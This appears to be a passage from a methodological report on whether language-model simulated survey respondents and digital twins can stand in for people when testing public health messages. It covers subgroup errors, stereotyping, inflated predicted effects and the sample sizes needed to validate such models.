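The copula and MiniMax-M3 are best considered tied, because their order depends on how much weight each part of the score gets. But the score does not reflect how much easier it is to tell the language models' answers from human ones. A simple classifier could separate every model's answers from human answers almost perfectly, but it could not separate human answers from those of a copula fitted to the whole sample. Combining models did not help, because averaging their answers removed even more of the variation between respondents.

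These comparisons favor the baselines because the lookup table, the random forest and the copula all learned from human answers to the same questions used in the test. An agency with a new draft has no such answers, and would have less need for a simulation if it did. A model that loses to these baselines is therefore a poor substitute for existing data, but it may still be useful where there are none.

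For a new draft, a fairer baseline would be to predict the average distribution of answers that the agency's earlier messages got on the same question. This forecast may be hard to beat, because answers usually vary much more between people than between messages. In the earlier example of invented drafts, the standard deviation was 1.1 for individual ratings and 0.3 for the drafts' true averages, so differences between drafts made up only about 7% of the total variance. But the forecast is the same for every new draft, so it can't help anyone choose between them. A language model that only reproduced how people usually answer the question could do equally well on all four measures and be no more useful for choosing a message.

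## Testing whether groups are reproduced accurately

A model can match the overall spread of answers to a question and still assign those answers to the wrong people. Agencies that buy advertising for particular audiences also need the answers to be right within each group.

### Three errors in one example

A model can get a group's average wrong, get the gap between two groups wrong, or make the members of a group too much alike. Suppose people in two groups of equal size rate a draft message from 1 to 5, with these invented results:

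| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, average rating | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Group B, average rating | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Both groups, average rating | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Gap between the groups | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.1 | 0.5 |

The **level error** is the model's average for a group minus the human average. It is +0.3 for group A and −0.3 for group B. Researchers summarize the errors across many groups by dropping the signs and taking the average, as Mercer and Lau did with their benchmarks. Here that average is 0.3. The topline, the result for the whole sample, is still exactly right because the two errors cancel.

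The **gap error** is the model's gap minus the human gap, or 0.6 points. It also equals the difference between the two level errors, so a model that rated both groups 0.3 too high would still get the gap right. The **gap ratio** is the model's gap divided by the human gap, or 2.5. A ratio above 1 means that the model exaggerates the gap, a ratio between 0 and 1 that it understates the gap, and a negative ratio that it puts the groups in the wrong order. The ratio is unreliable when the human gap is close to zero, because a small change in the human answers can then change it greatly.

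The **within-group variance ratio** is the variance ratio from the previous section, calculated separately for each group. Here it is 0.25/1.21, or 0.21. The ratio for the whole sample would be 0.40, because the exaggerated gap between the groups adds back some of the variety missing within them.

These errors would change how the agency saw its audience. If the ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a random member of group A likes the draft more than a random member of group B about 60% of the time in reality, but 92% of the time in the simulation. An agency that trusted the simulation might pay for a second message that group B doesn't need.

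### Why small groups are hard to check

Measuring these errors requires answers from many people. If 40 people in a group answer a yes-or-no question and about half say yes, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25/40), or about 15 percentage points. For the gap between two such groups, it is about 22 points. Reducing the margin for the gap to 5 points would take roughly 770 people per group.

With 40 people per group in the example, the human gap of 0.4 would have a margin of error of nearly 0.5, so the true gap could be anything from zero to 0.9. The model's gap might be slightly too large, or there might be no real gap at all. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* mentions an earlier test in which errors averaged 10 points for subgroups and reached 30 for the smallest. Some of those 30 points may have been sampling error in the human answers.

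Pollsters often estimate opinion in small groups with a multilevel model, a statistical model that borrows information from larger groups. Suppose 50% of all adults support a policy, Black adults support it 15 points more than average, and Republicans support it 25 points less. Adding these up predicts 40% support among Black Republicans. If the survey includes 40 Black Republicans and 60% of them support the policy, the multilevel model combines the two figures:

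estimate = w × 60% + (1 − w) × 40%, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

Here s is the standard error of the group's own figure, about 8 points, and τ is how far groups typically differ from their predictions. If τ is 5 points, w is about 0.29 and the estimate is 46%. With 400 Black Republicans, s would fall to 2.5 points, w would rise to 0.8, and the estimate would be 56%.

Borrowing makes estimates more accurate on average, but it is risky for combined groups. Black Republicans may have reasons for their views that neither Black adults nor Republicans in general share. If their true support is 60%, the estimate of 46% is 14 points too low, which is more than its calculated margin of about 8 points. A language model that adds up what it associates with "Black" and "Republican" would make a similar mistake. The survey estimate and the model's answer could therefore agree closely and both be wrong, and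 only more interviews with Black Republicans can show whether they are.

### Pew's digital twins

Pew Research Center tested digital twins of its own panel members in a report published on 30 September 2026. As Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) describe in *Necessary for What?*, Pew gave a language model each member's demographic profile and earlier answers and asked it to complete new questionnaires as that person. Pew then compared the twins' answers with the panel's by race, age and party.

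Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. The results varied with the AI model. Since each twin imitated a real panel member, the errors can't be due to a sample with the wrong mix of people.

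Nearly universal answers from a model are a serious problem for message testing. In Illinois, 63% of the movable middle trusted doctors for COVID-19 information. A model that raised this share to 98% would hide nearly all the people who need a different messenger and reduce the variance in the answers to less than a tenth of its real value. It would also distort the gap between the movable middle and any group it treated differently.

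### Party, rare groups and the order of facts

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) report a similar pattern in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, an unfinished draft. They had language models answer 30 policy questions as if they were participants in the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an American survey with more than 17,000 respondents. For each question, they compared the simulated and real percentages in favor. The table shows the median error across the 30 questions for four of the models.

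| Median error (percentage points) | Everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5 | 11.7 | 11.2 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 8.4 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |

Of these four models, Grok and Gemini have the most accurate overall results but the largest errors for Republicans. In every model tested except GPT-5 mini, errors were larger for Republicans than for the other two party groups. Shor and colleagues also found that the models relied heavily on party, and much less on other characteristics, to infer a person's views.

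Companies often suggest using simulated respondents for people who are hard to recruit. The draft argues that models get much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans, but its own figures, which cover only the outdated GPT-3.5 Turbo, give little support for this:

| Group | People in the survey | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 |
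| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 |

The error for Black Republicans is slightly smaller than for White Republicans, even though the human figures for the 121 Black Republicans have a margin of error of about 9 points. Party affected the error more than how rare the group was. The model seemed to get the majority position right less often for Black Republicans (50% of issues) than for White Republicans (83%), but the majority is easy to get wrong in a group that is nearly evenly split. The results are still bad for the companies' suggestion, because an error of 27 points makes the simulation useless for Black Republicans whether or not it is worse for others.

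Shor and colleagues also tested whether the order of the facts in a persona matters. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same facts about 200 people in 100 random orders, without changing the wording. The gap between the lowest and highest support for a policy was 6 to 20 points, depending on the question. Support for expanding Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes, ranged from 66% to 76%. Typical variation was smaller than these extremes suggest, with a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points. Some of the variation may also come from the model's ordinary randomness, which the researchers could have measured by running one order 100 times.

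### Stereotypes and lost variety

Peng and colleagues examined whether detailed profiles, which included hundreds of a person's earlier answers, prevented their digital twins from stereotyping. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answer was on average 0.25 away from the real person's answer. It was only 0.13 away from the answer of a twin given just demographic facts, so the earlier answers had hardly changed the twins' responses.

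The researchers take this as evidence of stereotyping, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. People's answers include moods, slips and other variation that no profile could predict. Even if a model perfectly predicted each person's average answer, its predictions could be closer to guesses based on demographics than to what people said on a particular day.

The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. Many health campaigns are aimed mainly at people with less education and lower incomes. On one health question, the twins overstated their human counterparts' willingness to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone, an error that a health agency might find encouraging.

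Chen and colleagues measured stereotyping as the share of the variance in answers explained by a person's group. In the example at the start of this section, the group explains 3% of the variance in people's ratings and 50% in the model's. The difference is so large because the model's ratings have both a wider gap between the groups and less variety within them, and both increase the share.

Real models can be further off than this. In the General Social Survey, political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the models' answers. With about 100 simulated answers divided among seven political groups, chance alone would account for about 6%, far too little to explain the result for banks. The models exaggerated differences for nearly every combination of question and group, including when the researchers used Cramér's V, a measure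 of association that doesn't require turning answers into numbers. The larger models stereotyped at least as strongly as the smallest one.

Chen and colleagues then used the models to choose which group to target, a task close to what an agency does. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times too large and would have led an agency to target the wrong group in 50% to 72% of cases. In the international survey, they produced divisions between groups that don't exist among real people in up to 41% of cases.

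### Vaccination intentions in the Understanding America Study

On health questions, models both exaggerate and flatten the gaps between groups. In *Evaluating the Bias in LLMs for Surveying Opinion and Decision Making*, Khaokaew, Salim and colleagues (2025) asked four small open models a question from the Understanding America Study, a survey panel run by the University of Southern California. Between March 2020 and January 2021, Americans on the panel had said how likely they were to get a coronavirus vaccine once one became available. Each prompt gave a respondent's age, gender, income, race, education and level of worry, and described one of four stages of the pandemic in 2020.

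The paper compares groups by dividing the lowest share in any group by the highest, so a result of 1 means no difference. It calls this share "vaccine acceptance" but defines it as the percentage who would *not* get vaccinated, so the table describes refusal.

| Lowest refusal rate divided by highest | By race | By income | By education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
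| Ministral | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

In Gemma 2's responses, refusal was about 16 times as common in the most reluctant education group as in the least reluctant one. The paper gives no matching ratios for the survey, so it is unclear how far this exceeds the real difference, though a factor of 16 is hard to believe. The direction of the error is clearer for race. Black survey respondents were more likely to refuse than White or Asian respondents, but most of the models gave all three groups nearly the same rate. Even Gemma 2, which correctly gave Black respondents the highest rate, understated the differences.

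An agency using Galactica would have found no group that needed special attention, while one using Gemma 2 would probably have spent its budget on people with a particular level of education. Both models are old and weak, but the choice also matters among leading models. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three of them and found that they sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question.

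### Why gaps can be both exaggerated and flattened

Wang and colleagues built twins of members of the same panel Pew used, from 15 demographic facts and eight earlier answers. They examined 1,281 gaps between groups on questions about economic inequality, and about as many in a survey on national identity. Contrary to Pew's finding, the median gap in the twins' answers was about a fifth of the human gap in both surveys. For example, the share who did not want the federal government to prioritize reducing economic inequality was 20 points lower among Black respondents than among White ones. In seven of the eleven main models, the twins of the two groups were within 5 points of each other.

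The way researchers obtain the answers may help explain the conflict. The table shows what happens to two invented 20-point gaps if the model has learned the true share of each group that would say yes.

| | Question 1: groups A and B | Question 2: groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| True shares | 60% and 40% (gap 20) | 90% and 70% (gap 20) |
| Majority of three answers | 65% and 35% (gap 30) | 97% and 78% (gap 19) |
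| Single most likely answer | 100% and 0% (gap 100) | 100% and 100% (gap 0) |

If a model always gives the most likely answer, everyone in a group answers the same way. This exaggerates the gap between two groups when they are on different sides of 50% and erases it when they are on the same side. Taking the majority of three answers, as Khaokaew and colleagues did, has a similar but milder effect. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in their main models by averaging the probabilities of all the answers.

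The choice of gaps also affects the results. Wang and colleagues calculated their ratio only for gaps of at least 5 points that were statistically significant among people, so it can't reflect gaps that appeared only in a model's answers, which Chen and colleagues did count. Selecting large human gaps also favors those inflated by chance, which makes the model's gaps look too small. But this can't be the main reason they look small, because a regression trained on people's answers recovered 74% of the typical gap on economic inequality and 55% on national identity.

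Different measures can even lead to opposite conclusions about the same answers. If the model in the first example had given the groups averages of 3.7 and 3.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each, its gap would be half the human one, and the gap ratio would show flattening. But group membership would account for 10% of the variance, compared with 3% among people, so the measure that Chen and colleagues used would show stereotyping. Both results would be correct, because the model would have reduced the gap between the groups and reduced the variation within them even more.

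How accurately models reproduce differences between groups depends on the topic, even when the method stays the same. Ratto used ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, including health, and found that models exaggerated gaps on some topics, compressed them on others, and rarely identified which groups differed most. Wang and colleagues found that their median model reproduced 76% of the gaps in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the gaps in attitudes. Accuracy also depends on which groups are compared. Gaps by income kept 71% of their size, while attitude gaps by religion disappeared in the median model.

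Ratto's results seem to contradict the finding about circumstances, because on some questions the models erased differences in access to services and other lived experience. A likely explanation is that income predicts a person's savings much better than it predicts whether they could get the care they needed. A health agency should therefore be wary of simulated answers about access to clinics, even from a model that does well on household finances.

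Ratto also found that the models' answers for groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. In the example at the start, predicting 3.6 for both groups gives a level error of 0.2, compared with the model's 0.3. When two groups are the same size and the topline is right, this baseline is more accurate whenever the model more than doubles the gap or reverses it. But the baseline can't help decide which group to target, because it predicts no gap between them.

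### How much richer profiles help

The strongest reason for optimism is that models use relevant information about people. When Wang and colleagues gave the twins only a person's eight earlier answers, the median model reproduced 22.6% of the gaps on economic inequality. Adding the person's demographic profile raised this to 41.8%. Larger models reproduced 6 to 18 percentage points more of the gaps than smaller ones from the same family, and the best models reached about 60%. The regression reached 82%, but it was fitted to human answers to the same questions.

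But most of the gain seems to come from the group label. The profile without any earlier answers reproduced 40% of the gaps. In another test, the researchers kept each person's earlier answers but swapped in the profile of another person chosen at random. They then compared ownership of stocks, bonds or funds outside a retirement account across income groups. Among the real people, those with household incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 points more likely to own them than those earning $30,000 to $50,000. The twins differed by 51 points when grouped by the income in the prompt, but only 2 points when grouped by the real person's income.

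In a related check, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė changed demographic facts in their personas and found that the models' answers changed in response to every one of them, including in ways that people's answers did not support. This isn't necessarily a problem for an agency that only needs group averages, since a label such as income gives the right result if income really does predict savings. But the agency can't assume that a twin's answers reflect a person's views just because the prompt contains those views.

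More detail can also make the simulated answers less accurate. When Wang and colleagues expanded invented personas from four facts to nine, including occupation and city, errors increased for the population and for groups. Adding people's real profiles made some gaps between groups more accurate and reversed others. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap error on economic inequality fell by 1.9 points, but the model put the groups in the wrong order in 104 more comparisons. In one comparison, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the government isn't responsible for providing an adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models reversed the difference. An agency choosing audiences would need to count such reversals separately, because they can increase even when the average error falls.

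Even a small random sample of people can estimate a group's average answers more accurately than digital twins. Peng and colleagues built each twin from hundreds of a person's earlier answers, but the twins' average answers still differed from the human averages by about 0.35 standard deviations, roughly the typical error of a random sample of eight people. A random sample of 40 people from a hard-to-reach group would have a standard error of 0.16 standard deviations, less than half as large, even though its margin of error on a yes-or-no question would be 15 percentage points.

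## Testing whether the model predicts the effect of a message, and on whom

Predicting how people will answer a question is different from predicting how a message will change their answers. A model could match every answer people gave before a campaign and still be wrong about the campaign's effect. It is also possible for a model to get every average wrong but predict the effect correctly, because an error that is the same with and without the message cancels out when the two averages are subtracted.

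A high correlation can hide the second failure. Suppose a company tests its model on many questions and reports how well the model's averages correlate with those of people who have read a message. Across the questions, average willingness without a message has a standard deviation of 25 points, while the messages' effects have a standard deviation of 3 points and are unrelated to the starting levels. A model that ignored the messages and repeated the answers people give without them would reach a correlation of 25/√(25² + 3²), or 0.99. To test whether a model predicts effects, researchers have to subtract the control group's average from the message group's, separately for people and for the model, and then compare the differences.

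*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) scores simulations on both measures and checks whether the same groups score poorly on each. It also reruns simulations after altering the text of three messages, including one about scientific consensus. An agency could copy this check by deleting a message's main claim. If the predicted effect barely changes, the model is probably not responding to that claim.

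### When errors cancel

A model's error can be constant in log odds but not in percentage points. Suppose a message raises the log odds of saying yes by 0.4 for both people and the model. If 50% of people say yes without the message, it raises that to 60%, an effect of 10 points. If the model starts at 90%, the message raises that to 93%, an effect of 3 points. The model predicts the change in log odds correctly but underestimates the effect in percentage points because it starts so close to 100%.

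The message can also change whom the model imitates. *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* (2026) cites work by Lin and colleagues showing that an intervention can alter the implied population even when the written personas stay the same. This could happen with the earlier flu prompt. In the control condition, the prompt doesn't mention whether the woman reads health advice. In the message condition, she has just read a message from her county health department, which may suggest someone who pays attention to health advice. The comparison would then be partly between two kinds of women, a problem that random assignment solves in a human experiment.

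*Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap* examines a panel of personas playing a strategic game. A mixture of personas can easily match people's overall choices, while estimates of how the panel responds to a change in the game remain imprecise.

### Seventy survey experiments

The best evidence that models can predict effects comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2026). The team collected 70 American survey experiments with nationally representative samples. All were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance. Together, the experiments measured 469 effects on 119,330 participants. The team had GPT-4 answer as hypothetical respondents who had seen the experimental texts, then calculated each effect by comparing the simulated answers between conditions, as in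 a human experiment.

The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. In an earlier version of the study, a 2024 preprint covering 476 effects, the correlation was 0.85. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human participants. Memorization is an unlikely explanation, because the correlation stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted when the model's training data ended. Prominent open-weight models also did well, so an agency could get similar results from a model it stores itself.

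A high correlation across 70 experiments doesn't guarantee that a model can rank the messages within one. Suppose the average effect varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 5 points, because minds are easier to change on some topics, and effects within an experiment vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2 points. A model that predicted each experiment's average exactly, but gave every message in the experiment that same prediction, would reach a correlation of 5/√(5² + 2²), or 0.93. Agencies choose among messages on one topic, so this model wouldn't help them choose.

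Megastudies come closer to an agency's problem, because each one tests many interventions against the same outcome. In a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, but they were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. When interventions have similar effects, sampling error accounts for more of the measured differences between them, which may explain some of the drop. But an agency's drafts are often similar too, so it should expect accuracy closer to the megastudy results than to 0.85.

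A model that forecasts as well as experts is useful to a local health department that has none. Agencies with experts can use both kinds of forecast. Steve Bickley (2026), an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in an article on the study that combining human and model forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

In one of the study's tests, Ashokkumar and colleagues checked whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. They were concerned about misuse, because even if a model refuses to write an anti-vaccination message, someone could still use it to choose the most damaging one from an existing set. A health agency could use the same ability to decide which rumors to answer first.

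### Effects that are too large

According to Bickley, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The correlation doesn't reflect this, because doubling every prediction leaves it unchanged. The error may not matter to an agency that only wants to pick the best message, but one deciding whether a campaign is worth its cost would expect about twice as many extra vaccinations as it gets. An agency using the predictions to plan a human trial would recruit only about a quarter of the people it needs, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect.

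*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (Cui, Li and Zhou, 2024) also found inflated effects. The study used GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 to repeat 156 experiments from psychology and management journals, in which participants read a scenario and said how they would react. The models replicated 73% to 81% of the main effects, but the effects were two to three times as large as those in humans. The models replicated fewer results on race, gender and ethics, which health campaigns often touch on.

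Where the original studies found no significant effect, the models produced one in 68% to 83% of cases. Some of the original studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. But an agency screening draft messages this way could get significant results for most of the messages that have no effect.

Li suggests in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study* that the models' effects are larger partly because simulated participants differ so little from one another. Cui and colleagues measured effect size by comparing the difference between conditions with the variation within them. If a message raises the average rating by 0.2 points and individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.1, the effect is 0.18 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, the same 0.2-point rise is an effect of 0.40. An effect can therefore look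 more than twice as large as it should even when the model predicts the change in the average perfectly.

That can't be the whole explanation, because models also exaggerate effects when researchers divide by the human standard deviation. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) scaled effects this way for an experiment in which people read news-style texts on crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. On average, the texts moved readers' opinions on the topic they had read about by 0.10 standard deviations. The study simulated 400 respondents for each text, using ordinary demographic personas and a new kind built around people's predispositions.

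| Average effect on the text's own topic | Standard deviations |
|---|---|
| People | 0.10 |
| Qwen, demographic personas | 0.64 |
| Qwen, new personas | 0.39 to 0.48 |
| Gemma, demographic personas | 0.45 |
| Gemma, new personas | 0.31 |

Qwen's demographic personas reproduced the pattern of human effects well, with a correlation of 0.85, but their effects were more than six times too large. The new personas reduced the typical error across all the effects, at best to 0.15 standard deviations. The human effects were so small that predicting no effect for any text would probably have produced an even smaller error.

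The predictions in these studies are too large by a factor that ranges from about two to more than six, and the factor differs between models given the same texts. An agency therefore cannot correct every prediction by dividing by the same number. It would have to estimate the factor from human experiments with similar messages, using the same model and prompt.

### Asking the model directly

A language model can also forecast effects without simulating a panel. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the published plans of 39 studies and asked them to predict the effects. The studies' results first came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Across 889 effects, the best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations. That model did substantially better than predicting zero every time, and better than predicting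 the average effect of the other studies.

This is strong evidence that current models can forecast new experiments, including the size of their effects. The average error was larger, at 0.093, so some forecasts missed by much more than the median. Even the median error is sizable for choosing between good drafts, since it is about the same as the 0.05 difference between the health and addiction versions of the Real Cost ads. The comparison is rough, though, because most economics experiments test something other than a message, and errors shared by two forecasts would cancel when an agency compares the forecasts.

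Maiorano (2026), in *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?*, compared personas with a simpler prompt. The website Upworthy used to test several headlines for an article by showing them to different visitors and counting clicks. Maiorano selected 190 of these tests that had a clear winner and had two models score how likely a reader was to click each headline. Each model gave three scores as each of ten demographic personas, and 30 scores as a generic reader with no demographic description.

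| Best headline identified | Ten personas | Generic reader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.1% | 54.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 42.0% | 61.7% |

Choosing at random would have been right about 30% of the time in a larger set of Upworthy tests, so the personas did somewhat better than guessing, and the generic reader did much better. Leaving out ties, GPT-4.1 ordered about 67% of headline pairs correctly as a generic reader and 54% with the personas. Maiorano tried six ways of combining the personas' scores on a larger set of tests, and none did as well as the generic reader.

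For about half a year of the archive's tests, in 2013 and 2014, Upworthy may not have assigned headlines properly at random. Without those tests, the generic reader still led the personas by 11 percentage points with Gemini and 22 with GPT-4.1. In a less controlled comparison of Reddit post titles, however, the personas chose the best title more often (40.3% against 30.2%). Maier and colleagues also found that demographic facts helped models tell personal care products apart. Maiorano, who has a commercial interest in tools that simulate how audiences respond to text, doesn't claim to know why the personas did worse on headlines.

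Clicking on a headline, like rating it highly, is also different from being persuaded by it. Still, any agency can cheaply compare a single generic prompt with a panel of personas on its past messages. If the prompt ranks them as well as the panel does, the personas add nothing to the ranking. The main thing they could add is a prediction of whether a message works better for one group than another, which a generic reader can't provide.

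### One message, two groups

Effect heterogeneity means that the same message has different effects on different groups. Suppose a message raises willingness to get vaccinated by 4 points in group A and lowers it by 2 points in group B, which is the same size. Suppose also that the model predicts a rise of 2 points in both groups.

| Effect of the message (points) | People | Model | Model's error |
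|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | +4 | +2 | −2 |
| Group B | −2 | +2 | +4 |
| Both groups together | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Difference between A and B | +6 | 0 | −6 |

The overall effect the model predicts is in the right direction and only 1 point too high. But an agency that relied on the model's predictions would show the message to everyone, which would raise willingness in the population by 1 point. Showing it only to group A would raise willingness in the population by 2 points and cost less.

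Checking the model's accuracy separately in each group seems like an obvious safeguard. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 was broadly accurate across demographic groups, with some differences that favored white and Republican samples. The Republican result is surprising because studies by Pew and by Shor and colleagues found that models were especially inaccurate about Republicans' opinions. The studies used different models and methods, but the contrast fits the idea that predicting a group's opinions is a different task from predicting its reactions to messages.

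Equal accuracy in each group doesn't show that a model predicts the differences between them, however. Here are four invented messages, for which the model predicts the same effect in both groups:

| | Effect on group A | Effect on group B | Model, either group | Real difference, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | +2 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Message 2 | +1 | +3 | +2 | −2 |
| Message 3 | +2 | +4 | +3 | −2 |
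| Message 4 | +5 | +3 | +4 | +2 |

The model predicts no difference between groups A and B for any message, yet its predictions correlate with the real effects at 0.75 in each group, because some messages are better than others for people in general. Someone assessing its fairness could conclude from these correlations that it works equally well for both groups. But an agency using it would send message 4 to everyone, even though message 3 works better in group B. To test heterogeneity, researchers have to subtract one group's effect from the other's, for people and for the model, and compare those differences.

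The natural baseline is to predict the overall effect for every group. It may be hard to beat, because people often respond to messages in similar ways. In the national test by Civis Analytics, for example, the same story worked best in every group. As with opinions, the baseline is more accurate than any model that more than doubles the real difference between two groups. Models that exaggerate differences in opinion could easily exaggerate differences in effects too.

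### What little evidence there is on differences

Cui and colleagues also tested interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another. Effect heterogeneity is an interaction between the message and group membership. The models replicated 46% to 63% of interactions, compared with 73% to 81% of main effects.

Those figures are less impressive than they look if a replication means a significant result in the same direction. The models produced significant results about three-quarters of the time even where people had shown no effect. A model that produced significant interactions at that rate, but in random directions, would still replicate about 38% of the interactions found in people. Replicating interactions also doesn't necessarily show that a model can predict differences between groups of people, because the second factor in a scenario experiment can be another detail of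 the story, such as whether a manager apologizes.

Researchers in Serbia tested whether models could predict individual people's reactions. Bojić, Felfernig and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*, had 1,511 people react to 56 social media posts, then asked 27 language models to predict each person's reactions from a description of their demographics, attitudes or both. When the models had to choose between "like" and "dislike", their predictions scored 0.29 on a measure where 0 means no better than ignoring the person and the post, and 1 means perfect. A conventional text classifier, which learns from the words in its input, scored 0.36.

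The classifier had the advantage of training on human reactions. But Bojić and colleagues conclude that the models succeeded by using the meaning of the text, not by simulating individuals. Models that work this way would predict well which texts people like but poorly who likes them, which is the pattern in the four-message table. This is only indirect evidence about persuasion, because people can like a post without changing their minds.

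### Why testing differences takes so many people

Human experiments measure differences between groups much less precisely than overall effects. Suppose N people take part, half see a message, and individual answers have a standard deviation of σ. The variance of an average is σ² divided by the number of people in it, and when researchers subtract one average from another, the variances add up. The overall effect compares two averages of N/2 people each, so its variance is

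σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2) = 4σ²/N.

Now split the sample into two equal groups. Each group's effect compares two averages of N/4 people, which gives a variance of 8σ²/N. The difference between the two effects has the variance of both, or 16σ²/N. The standard errors are the square roots:

overall effect: 2σ/√N  
difference between the groups' effects: 4σ/√N.

The difference therefore has twice the standard error of the overall effect. It is also usually smaller. If a message has an overall effect of 5 points, the effects might be 6.25 points in one group and 3.75 in the other, a difference of 2.5. Measuring a difference half as large as the overall effect with the same relative precision requires half the standard error, so the difference's standard error has to shrink by a factor of four. This takes 16 times as many people because the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size.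 The statistician Andrew Gelman made this argument in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) and explained it again in a 2023 post of the same name.

Gelman also asked students about a study that has an 80% chance of detecting the overall effect. Such a study has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference between groups that is half as large. Nearly all the significant differences found in such studies would be exaggerated by a factor of at least 2.8, because smaller estimates wouldn't be significant. A published list of differences between groups is thus a poor standard for judging a model, since a model that matched it closely would reproduce the exaggerations too.

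For a small group, the factor of 2 becomes 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's share of the sample. This factor is 3.1 for a group that makes up 12% of the sample. The table shows how many people a test of one message against a control group needs to have an 80% chance of detecting effects of various sizes. It assumes a yes-or-no question that splits people about evenly.

| What the test has to detect | People needed |
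|---|---|
| Overall effect of 5 points | 3,100 |
| Difference of 5 points between two equal groups | 12,500 |
| Difference of 2.5 points between two equal groups | 50,000 |
| Difference of 2.5 points between a group of 12% and everyone else | 119,000 |

The last figure is roughly the total number of participants in the 70 experiments in the *Nature* study. The average experiment had about 1,700. Even if all of them had been split between one message and a control group, the difference in the message's effect between two equal groups of people would have a margin of error of about 9.5 points. A human experiment of this size could not reliably distinguish the real difference of 6 points in the earlier example from the model's prediction of zero. In the smaller Illinois test, the margin was nearly 14 points.

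Pooling many experiments helps show whether a model predicts differences between groups in general. Suppose true overall effects vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, true differences between groups vary with a standard deviation of 3, and every experiment has 1,700 people. By the earlier reliability formula, a perfect model's predictions would correlate at about 0.93 with the measured effects but only 0.53 with the measured differences. Researchers could detect a correlation of 0.53 across several hundred effects, but they would have to report that 0.53 is the ceiling, or a perfect model would look mediocre. An agency still couldn't tell from a good average over hundreds of experiments whether the model is right about one particular message and group.

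Asking people the same question before and after the message reduces the number of people needed. If the two answers correlate at 0.8 in both conditions, adjusting for the first answer removes 64% of the variance (0.8²), and the required sample falls from the 50,000 in the table to about 18,000. That is still nearly as many people as the Behavioural Insights Team recruited to test four messages, and it is enough to test only one.

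## What studies on real health messages have shown

Most of the evidence so far comes from politics, consumer products and general surveys. Researchers have also tested models on real health messages, but mostly on whether they match people's ratings of a message, and those ratings are a poor guide to which of two messages works better.

### Smokers' ratings of quitting messages

In *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins*, Han, Devkota and colleagues (2026) used ratings that 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 gave to 124 messages. The smokers belonged to an opt-in panel and were trying to quit or planned to within a month. Some messages suggested ways to distract oneself from a craving, while others encouraged smokers to accept it and stay in the present moment. Each person saw ten randomly chosen messages and rated each from 1 to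 5 on its wording, its help with cravings and its help with quitting. This gave 3,010 sets of ratings, or about 24 per message.

The researchers built a digital twin of each smoker from 23 personal facts and the smoker's ratings of seven messages, then had the twin predict the smoker's ratings of the other three. They tried five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast.

| Exact ratings predicted correctly | Wording | Help with cravings | Help with quitting |
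|---|---|---|---|
| Best digital twin | 49% | 45% | 49% |
| Best model without the person's earlier ratings | 39% | 34% | 33% |

A logistic regression and a random forest got between 30% and 38%. Han and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The highest kappa was 0.30, for help with quitting. With 49% observed agreement, this implies that chance alone would have produced about 27%.

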